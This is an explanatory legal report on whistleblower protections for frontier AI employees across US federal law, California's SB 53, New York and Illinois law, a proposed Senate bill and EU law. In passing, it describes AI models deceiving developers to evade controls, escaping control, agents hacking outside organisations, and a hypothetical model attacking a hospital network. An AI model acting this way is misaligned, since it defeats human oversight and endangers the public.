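The federal contractor law has received little attention in debates about AI, but it may be the best general federal protection for someone worried about a danger that breaks no law. Frontier developers increasingly sell to the government, as Google does under its Pentagon agreement. An employee who suffers retaliation complains to the inspector general, the internal watchdog of the agency concerned, and can later sue.

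It is unsettled whether this would help a researcher whose work is unrelated to the government's contract. The statute does not expressly require the danger to arise from the contract, but most of the other items on its list concern contracts, and a court could read the whole list that way. The law also excludes some disclosures connected with intelligence agencies.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which created the trade-secret immunity, requires employers to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that does. An employer cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under the federal trade-secret statute from an employee it did not notify in this way. The immunity does not stop a company from dismissing the employee, and its wording leaves room to argue that the company can still sue for breach of contract. It also does not excuse breaking into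 files the employee had no right to see.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, with or without a union. A joint protest against a non-disparagement clause would probably qualify, but a joint warning about a model is less likely to. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal for disloyalty of television technicians who, during a labour dispute, handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. AI researchers who publicly warned that their employer's product was dangerous, without mentioning their own working conditions, would seem to be in a similar position.

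The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to do things like hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees. A research lead who assigns work to six people may be a supervisor, and is also likely to know more than they do. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that merely offering ordinary employees a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms was unlawful. The ruling did not protect most supervisors, and the Board often reverses itself when its political majority changes.

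### California's limits on secrecy terms

California also restricts what employers may put in a contract. Its Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, followed a campaign by Ifeoma Ozoma, who had broken a nondisclosure agreement to allege discrimination at Pinterest. Employers may not use a non-disparagement clause or an exit agreement to stop people from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", which include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. Exit agreements covered by the Act must state this right and give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline was harsh, but it would usually have included five business days.

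The Act does not protect someone who describes a lawful project. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. An OpenAI representative said the company had "squeezed" the tests into a week, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint of a later Post story. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. If the employees who complained were right, the hurried testing broke a pledge to the White House, but that pledge was voluntary and not a law, so a former employee bound by the exit agreement could not have relied on the Act to talk about the testing. Even if the testing had been illegal, OpenAI might have argued that a model's danger to people outside the company is not an act "in the workplace".

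### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011 under Dodd-Frank. The rule forbids anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

In June 2024 one or more anonymous insiders complained to the SEC that OpenAI had broken this rule. On July 1 their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to press for action. The letter also went to Congress, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave it to the newspaper that published The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. The complaint itself is still confidential. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from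 Kohn's law firm, lists four kinds of term it objected to:

1. Non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC. Telling a regulator that a company has deceived its investors is highly disparaging, so a clause without an exception appears to forbid it.
2. A duty to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The employee would have to reveal the report to the company it was about, and the company could say no.
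3. Confidentiality requirements that covered the agreements themselves. If the agreements broke securities rules, these requirements hid the evidence from the agency that enforces those rules.
4. Waivers of whistleblower awards. When the SEC imposes more than $1 million in sanctions, Dodd-Frank entitles an eligible informant to between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. An employee who waives the award may still report, but has much less reason to risk a career by doing so.

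The last allegation has the best public support, since the General Release that Vox published contained such a waiver, though it still allowed reports to government agencies. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the letter alleges that OpenAI prohibited employees from communicating with the SEC about violations, which is a stricter limit than the release imposes. The insiders may have been referring to other agreements, since the letter also mentions employment contracts and its exhibits are not public.

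Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about their right to report. His firm also argued that OpenAI might have broken the Defend Trade Secrets Act and Sarbanes-Oxley, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*.

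Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on August 1, after his staff had spoken to OpenAI's staff twice in July and requested records. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. The second question was useful because OpenAI should have had records of such requests if it required consent, and a lack of requests might itself have been a sign of a chilling effect. Grassley gave the company until August 15. His spokesperson told the Post that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff wanted.

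OpenAI replied through the press that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. A spokesperson said the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May, and Altman posted much the same on X. But NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the day before, in a letter to five other senators, OpenAI had made an exception for mutual agreements. In the letter, OpenAI also promised only to not enforce the other agreements, not to void them. These statements do not address the complaint very well, because three of its four allegations were not about non-disparagement.

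As of December 2026, no outcome of the complaint is public, and no SEC penalty against OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known. Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. SEC investigations are normally confidential, so the agency may have closed the matter without announcing it, may never have opened an investigation, or may still be working on it. OpenAI does not seem to have published any answers to Grassley's three questions. Grassley later sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites his letter to Altman as background to the bill.

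### What the SEC has punished before

Earlier cases suggest that the complaint was a serious one. Kohn's letter relied on several of them.

| Company | Year | What the company did | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KBR | 2015 | Told witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss them without its legal department's approval | $130,000 |
| BlueLinx | 2016 | Made departing staff notify the company before disclosing information, and waive awards | $265,000 |
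| Brink's | 2022 | Barred staff from disclosing confidential information without consent, on pain of $75,000 in damages | $400,000 |
| Monolith Resources | 2023 | Made departing staff waive awards | $225,000 |
| D. E. Shaw | 2023 | Barred staff from disclosing confidential information to outsiders, and made leavers declare that they had filed no complaints | $10 million |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | Made clients who received certain payments keep quiet about them | $18 million |

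The SEC's case against Monolith, an energy technology company, is the closest match to the published OpenAI release. Monolith's exit agreements expressly allowed departing employees to file complaints with government agencies, but the SEC still fined the company for making them give up any whistleblower award. Monolith was privately held, so being private would not have exempted OpenAI from the rule.

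D. E. Shaw, an investment firm that is also private, pressured departing employees in a way more similar to OpenAI. It made them sign the declaration to receive deferred pay, much as OpenAI made its departing employees sign a release to keep vested equity.

OpenAI's most natural defence would have been that it had never cancelled anyone's equity and had dropped the terms. KBR had a similar defence. It had changed its wording, and the SEC knew of no employee whom the old wording had stopped from reporting, but KBR still paid a penalty and agreed to contact people who had signed it.

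The J.P. Morgan fine was the largest the SEC had imposed for breaches of this rule alone. Activision Blizzard paid $35 million in 2023, but that settlement also covered failures in how the company collected information about workplace complaints for its disclosures to investors. J.P. Morgan's $18 million fine is only about 0.002 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in the first half of 2026. An order to write to everyone who had signed and tell them they could go to the SEC might have done more good than the fine.

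### When a safety fear becomes a securities matter

Rule 21F-17 protects communication about possible breaches of securities law, and a dangerous product is not by itself such a breach. Securities fraud generally requires a false or misleading statement about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence violates the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

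If a test shows that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the company releases the model without comment, an employee who tells the SEC is reporting a danger, but perhaps not fraud. If the company had told investors that the model passed all its biological tests, the same result would be evidence that it had lied to them. A vaguer statement, such as "we take safety seriously", would probably not be enough to show fraud, because courts tend to dismiss such claims as optimism that no investor relies on.

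David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement chief, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he said (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misled clients by exaggerating their use of AI. Hiding a danger from investors could be fraud on the same principle, but an employee who reported it would be relying on a less tested argument.

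Employees of private companies face a further difficulty because investors receive much of their information in confidential documents, and a safety researcher usually doesn't know what those documents say. The investors may have known all about the bad test when they bought their shares. Helen Toner told the Senate that insiders had to guess whether a concern was financial enough for the SEC, and not knowing what investors have been told is one reason that is hard to guess.

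### What changes when a developer registers its shares

A company that lists on a US stock exchange must register its shares and publish regular reports, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify the annual and quarterly ones. Employees can then compare what they know with what the company tells investors. Once the company is listed, Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees who report internally, which fills most of the gap that *Digital Realty* left.

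The main Sarbanes-Oxley protection depends on a company having registered securities or a duty to file reports, so filing for a listing is not enough. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed for a listing, but noted that the registration had "not yet become effective". Trading began on November 19, according to CBS News, and Anthropic's employees came under the Act around then. Employees at xAI should have been covered since SpaceX listed in June, provided that SpaceX includes xAI's results in its accounts.

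OpenAI's confidential filing in June did not give its staff the same protection. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until then, OpenAI's employees must report securities fraud to the SEC itself to get federal protection. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, but its London staff probably gain little, because courts have mostly refused to apply Sarbanes-Oxley to people who work abroad.

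Registration also gives employers a new argument for secrecy. News of a failed safety test can move the share price, and an employee who passes it to a friend who trades on it may break insider trading law. But in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court found that a former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, had not broken this law by telling an analyst about a fraud there, because he gained nothing and wanted to expose it. The ruling would not protect an employee from being fired for talking to an analyst.

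Outsiders have already started using OpenAI's planned listing to press the SEC. In May 2026, ten state attorneys general asked the agency to scrutinize the company's filings, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were worried about Altman's personal investments in companies that did business with OpenAI and about state pension funds that might have to buy the shares, not about dangerous models. No later whistleblower complaint to the SEC about a frontier developer's secrecy agreements has become as well known as the one from 2024. Others may well have been filed without becoming public, because Dodd-Frank lets people report anonymously through a lawyer, and the 2024 complaint became public only because someone leaked the letter.

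## What do US laws and bills written for AI add?

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, protects some employees who report dangers that break no law. The state's general whistleblower law does not cover such reports. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the report observed that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that legislators consider protecting people who report such risks in good faith.

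### Who can report what under SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Act's whistleblower rules, which are sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code. The rules bind frontier developers, defined as developers that have trained, or started to train, a general AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold. Others have very probably crossed it since, but companies don't always publish how much computing they use, so employees may not know whether the Act covers their employer.

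The fullest rights belong to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is hurt.
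4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees this definition covers. LawAI points out that it could include anyone who works on information security, since they address the risk of stolen weights, or only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that it covers most people whose work relates to safety. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties has a weaker claim to protection, though they may well be the first to notice a problem.

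A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The Act excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

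A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from such a risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. These sections apply to any general model a frontier developer makes, including models below the computing threshold.

### Why any employee can report a breach

Most of SB 53 is about what companies must publish and report. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

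Because these duties are now state law, any employee may report violations of them under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people who are not covered employees. For example, if a recruiter at a large developer learns that the company skipped a test its framework required, the law protects the recruiter for telling the attorney general. But the recruiter would have no violation to report if the company ran the test, described the result honestly and released a dangerous model anyway. Only a covered employee could use the separate protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

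This partly addresses Jacob Hilton's 2024 complaint about broken promises on testing. If such a promise is in the company's framework, breaking it is now illegal. But companies write their own frameworks, so the Act gives them a slight incentive to be vague. If a developer promises "at least four weeks of testing" and allows one, its staff have a clear breach to report. They would have very little to report if it had promised only "appropriate testing".

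The duty to report incidents is less useful as an early warning, because most kinds of critical safety incident only count as such once someone has been harmed. Ganz and Koch object in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that companies need not tell the state about a specific danger before it causes harm, which leaves employees to risk their careers by giving the warning themselves.

### Recipients, contracts and the anonymous channel

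SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. For warnings about dangers that break no law, the list leaves out journalists, outside evaluators and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives companies' incident reports. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, could therefore not rely on SB 53 for what he told the evaluator METR, even if he was a covered employee.

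Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. It also may not sign a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting lawbreaking under the general law. The consent requirement that OpenAI employees alleged in 2024 would now be illegal if it blocked these reports. A lifelong ban on public criticism could still comply with SB 53, as long as it didn't restrict reports to the permitted recipients.

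Large frontier developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Each month, the company must send the person who made a report an update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response, which implies a way to reply to someone it cannot identify. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a given report. This improves on a hotline run by a single executive, because directors who receive a warning cannot later claim that they were not told.

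Anonymity may be easy to break, though. If only 30 people at a company can use the channel and four of them worked on the test in question, the company can probably guess who wrote the report, and LawAI observes that nothing expressly forbids it from finding out. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the Act protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still lose their job.

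LawAI also criticises the lack of confidentiality for reports to the state. This criticism seems a little harsh, because covered employees may use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, and officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The protection is weaker after that review, because when the attorney general passes a report on to other officials, the Act requires strong consideration of trade secrets and security but doesn't mention the employee's identity.

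### What a fired employee can win

A covered employee who sues has the same favourable burden of proof as under the general law, and a court can award legal fees if the employee wins.

The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could, for instance, stop the dismissal while the case continues. The court must issue one if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules. When deciding on temporary relief, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. For someone on a sponsored visa, or a few months from a vesting date, a quick order could be worth more than damages three years later.

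The financial penalties are weaker. A large developer that publishes a misleading statement risks a fine of up to $1 million, but the general limit for retaliation is $10,000. Luskin criticizes the Act for not specifying back pay or damages and for still allowing companies to send claims to private arbitration. California could do little about arbitration, since federal law generally overrides state attempts to restrict it. Luskin also notes that employees in California can bring a claim for dismissal contrary to public policy, which is older than SB 53 and doesn't depend on its definitions.

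Outsiders cannot easily tell how much employees use these rights. California's public records law exempts reports from covered employees, and the attorney general's annual summaries of those reports, which omit names and details, do not begin until January 2027. Retaliation claims would normally be public in court but not in arbitration.

### Is SB 53 too narrow?

The most damaging gap is probably that the Act excludes contractors. Legislators removed them from the bill in the last amendments of September 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this left red-teamers and auditors unprotected. These outsiders often work under nondisclosure agreements too. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that the Act covers some contractors anyway. California presumes that workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise, which would help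 that argument, though the presumption has many exceptions.

The threshold of 50 people has attracted almost as much criticism. LawAI calls it unprecedented and notes that, read literally, it treats a risk of 49 deaths as not serious enough to report. I doubt many employees will ever calculate a figure that close to 50. Probability is a harder problem, because it is unclear whether a researcher who thinks a model has a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people has found a "material" risk. The researcher would have to decide without knowing what a court thinks.

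The single-incident rule excludes harms that build up over several incidents. A model that extorted one hospital after another, with a few deaths at each, might kill hundreds of people over a year without any one incident reaching the threshold. The Act also covers cyberattacks only when no human meaningfully oversees them. If a human criminal directed the attack in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, the danger might not count as a catastrophic risk under the Act. Employees might still be able to report the company's misleading account of its tests, especially if the company misrepresented its compliance with its own framework.

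Luskin also objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed many people. The exclusion could matter more as developers sell to the Pentagon. But Luskin overstates what whistleblowers must prove when she claims they must show that a risk is foreseeable and material, since they need only reasonable cause to believe that it is.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that SB 53 was too broad. They said the state already had robust whistleblower law and should not rewrite it for one industry. They also argued that tying protection to illegal acts set a clear standard, whereas researchers who experiment with new technology often disagree about what counts as a risk. They wrote, incorrectly, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report dangers to public health; that law is about fraud.

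Their point about disagreement matters because a company could face a lawsuit over a dismissal whenever an employee had reasonable cause to fear something that most colleagues thought safe. But SB 53 protects only reports to managers and officials, who can investigate a mistaken warning and drop it, and that does much less harm than a public false alarm. A better reason for limiting the right to covered employees, which LawAI gives, is that people who work on these risks will make better-informed reports. Anthropic supported the bill and cited its whistleblower protections as one reason.

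Even a well-informed report may achieve little. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene when a danger is lawful. Ganz and Koch cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The attorney general's office has said, however, that it is hiring an AI expert.

### New York dropped its protections and Illinois kept them

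New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower protections. The bill as introduced, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had a section on the rights of employees. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), that section would have protected contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes the reportable danger as a "substantial risk of critical harm", so whistleblowers would not have needed to show that a law had been broken.

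Cooley attributes the section's removal to the amended law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) dates it to an earlier amendment. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no similar provision.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, said that New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct. He was largely right, since Section 740 protects employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, even if it threatens fewer than 50 people. Those who lose most may be people employed by a subcontractor, such as an evaluation firm, rather than hired individually by the developer. New York's AI employees also don't get the anonymous channel and monthly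 updates that California requires. But from January, more conduct will count as a breach they can report, including misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failure to report incidents within 72 hours.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's rules. It has the same definition of a covered employee, ban on restrictive contracts and anonymous reporting channel. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients for reports, but leaves out California's provisions on burden of proof, legal fees and injunctions. It also creates no right to sue, so if a company punished an employee, the employee would have to rely on other laws.

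Illinois's general Whistleblower Act is unusually strong. It protects employees who believe in good faith that there is a substantial and specific danger and report it to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member. An ordinary engineer in Illinois is therefore protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, while in California only a covered employee would be.

SB 315 also added a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that protects any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. Unlike most of the sentences before it, this one doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. A court could read it as protecting an employee who went to a newspaper, but it could also decide that legislators meant the usual recipients. An employee would be unwise to rely on the broader reading until a court accepts it.

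The employee protections start on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. So during 2027, employees in Illinois cannot report a breach of the framework as a breach of state law. The Act may also affect few people, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco.

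### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the US Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of any employer, with no minimum for computing power, revenue or expected deaths. They could report a problem to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague able to deal with it.

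The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an advanced AI system. William Saunders's account of how engineers could have taken OpenAI's models would fit this definition well. An AI violation can be a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

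The words "failure to appropriately respond" could leave a first report of danger unprotected. Suppose a tester finds a dangerous ability and tells a manager at once. The company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so a strict court might find that the report doesn't qualify. If the manager ignores it, the tester can reasonably believe that the company has failed to respond and has a stronger claim to protection. Congress could solve this by protecting reports of the danger itself, as New York does.

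An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. The bill does not specify whether lost equity counts as pay, which matters to people who earn much of their income in shares. But it forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", so a former employee whom a company excluded from a share sale for talking to Congress might have a claim. SB 53 does not clearly offer such a claim.

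An employer could not use a contract to make anyone waive these rights, and an arbitration clause could not keep a worker from going to the Department of Labor or the courts. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, workers would first complain to the department and could go to federal court if it took more than 180 days to decide. The bill gives workers years to sue, but its procedure for the initial complaint comes from an aviation law that gives them only 90 days to file, so someone who waited a year might have missed the deadline for that complaint.

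The bill would mainly help people who have already suffered retaliation. Unlike SB 53, it would not require an anonymous reporting channel, updates to those who report concerns, or notice to employees of their rights.

### Could Congress weaken the state laws?

S. 1792 has no clause displacing state law, so employees in California would keep SB 53's protections and gain the federal remedies. But Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Other federal proposals from 2026 include amendment no. 6115 to the annual defence bill, the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Any such proposal could help or harm employees in California, depending on how it affected SB 53.

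A federal law that overrode only state rules about AI might leave California's general whistleblower law in force. Employees could still report violations, but the duties in SB 53 would no longer apply, and a misleading safety report might not break any state law. Congress could keep the whistleblower sections and replace the rest, but it would then need to create equivalent federal duties so that employees could report breaches of them.

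SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government. This exception requires no new legislation, and employees may not be able to see the contract.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that broke into a replica of a hospital network during a test, without human direction. An independent contractor ran the test. An engineer who helped train the model, but has no safety duties, saw the results. The contractor and the engineer both reasonably believe that a released copy could shut down dozens of hospitals in one night and kill more than 50 people. The company has followed its framework, described the test honestly and broken no law.

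The engineer and the contractor each tell a manager, who replies that the release will go ahead next month. They then write to the state attorney general. The company fires the engineer and ends the contractor's contract.

| Law | Contractor | Engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, if they work in California | Not protected, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Probably not protected, because the engineer has no safety duties |
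| New York Labor Law 740, if they work in New York | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| S. 1792, if Congress passes it | Probably protected | Probably protected |

In California, the person who found the danger has the least protection. SB 53 would very probably have protected a safety team employee who ran the same test, because the attack would be autonomous and could kill enough people in a single incident to meet the law's threshold.

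In New York, the company might argue that an unreleased model endangers nobody, but the planned release date makes that argument weak. Both workers told the company before they went to the attorney general, as the law generally requires. Under S. 1792, they can cite the manager's reply as a failure to respond appropriately.

Small changes to the facts would change these results. If the model could attack hospitals only with a skilled criminal directing it, even the safety employee in California might lose protection, while New York's law would still apply. If the company had published a false claim that the model could not break into hospitals on its own, the engineer in California could report that as a breach of SB 53, but the contractor still could not. If either of them had gone to a journalist instead of the attorney general, none of the three laws would have protected the disclosure.

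## What protection exists in the EU and the UK?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, subcontractors' staff, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, as well as former staff and job applicants who noticed a breach while being recruited. A contractor who tests models in Paris therefore has rights that a contractor in San Francisco lacks under SB 53. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report.

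A directive requires EU governments to write its rules into national law, and the deadline for this one was December 2021. A worker who sues an employer normally relies on that national law, so the details differ between countries.

### What the Directive requires

Companies with 50 or more workers must run a confidential internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the worker within three months what they are doing about it. National authorities must run external channels with similar deadlines, but in justified cases they can take up to six months to respond. Workers may go straight to the authority. Governments can decide whether anyone has to accept anonymous reports, but a worker who reported anonymously and is later identified has full protection.

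The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. A "breach" can be conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, or a violation that is very likely but has not yet happened.

If the worker suffers harm and sues, they must prove only that they made a report and that the harm occurred. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove it had duly justified grounds. This is more generous to workers than California's rule, under which the employee must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The Directive's examples of retaliation include bad references, industry blacklists and psychiatric referrals.

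Contracts cannot override these rights. A worker who makes a protected disclosure does not violate any duty of secrecy if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Employers cannot use an arbitration clause to make workers waive their rights.

The Directive protects people who go public, including to the press, in any of these situations:

1. They reported to an authority, with or without telling the employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
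2. They reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
3. They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company.

Three months is a long wait if a company plans to release a model in three weeks, so AI employees would probably rely on the danger ground. That ground seems to fit cases where a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards, but it fits a researcher's general fear about the next generation of models much less well.

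### Article 87 of the AI Act

The Directive covers listed areas of EU law, such as product safety and privacy. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extended it to breaches of that Act from August 2, 2026. The Act's duties on general-purpose models had begun a year earlier, so for twelve months an employee who saw a company break them could not be sure of protection for reporting it. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because it was a product safety law. That is plausible, but few employees would have wanted to rely on it before a court had confirmed it.

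The EU amended the Act shortly before Article 87 took effect, through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the package did not change Article 87 or its starting date. But the package postponed the main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, people who work on those systems have fewer breaches to report.

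The AI Act now requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. A company that fails to assess such a risk properly may therefore be breaking the law before any harm occurs. An employee who reports this does not have to meet a threshold like the 50 deaths or serious injuries in SB 53.

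The biggest gap is in the coverage of unreleased models, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

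An employee who finds a danger before launch still has two good arguments. The first is that the planned release is very likely to breach the Act. The second is that they had reasonable grounds to think the Directive covered their report, which is enough even if they were wrong. Both arguments are weaker if the company intends to use the model only internally.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

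The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 it launched an online tool for people with a professional connection to the companies it oversees. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office also has two channels for ordinary complaints, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that both require a name.

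eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the timetable. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether the case is one it can handle. It then reports back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI, which gave the AI Office some advice on the tool's policies, adds that three dedicated staff members receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

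The AI Office cannot stop a company from guessing who wrote an anonymous report, or from firing that person. Until August 2026 it could offer little except confidentiality, and even now an employee who suffers retaliation has to rely on the employment law of the country where they work. Unlike the SEC, the AI Office pays no rewards.

When the tool opened, AIWI cautioned that the AI Office had yet to prove it could enforce the Act. The Office has since started enforcing it, sending its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is not publicly known whether a whistleblower prompted any of them.

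The Commission has published no figures on how many people have used the tool. The Directive requires governments to submit yearly any statistics they have on reports made to national authorities, but this duty does not extend to the AI Office.

### The code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

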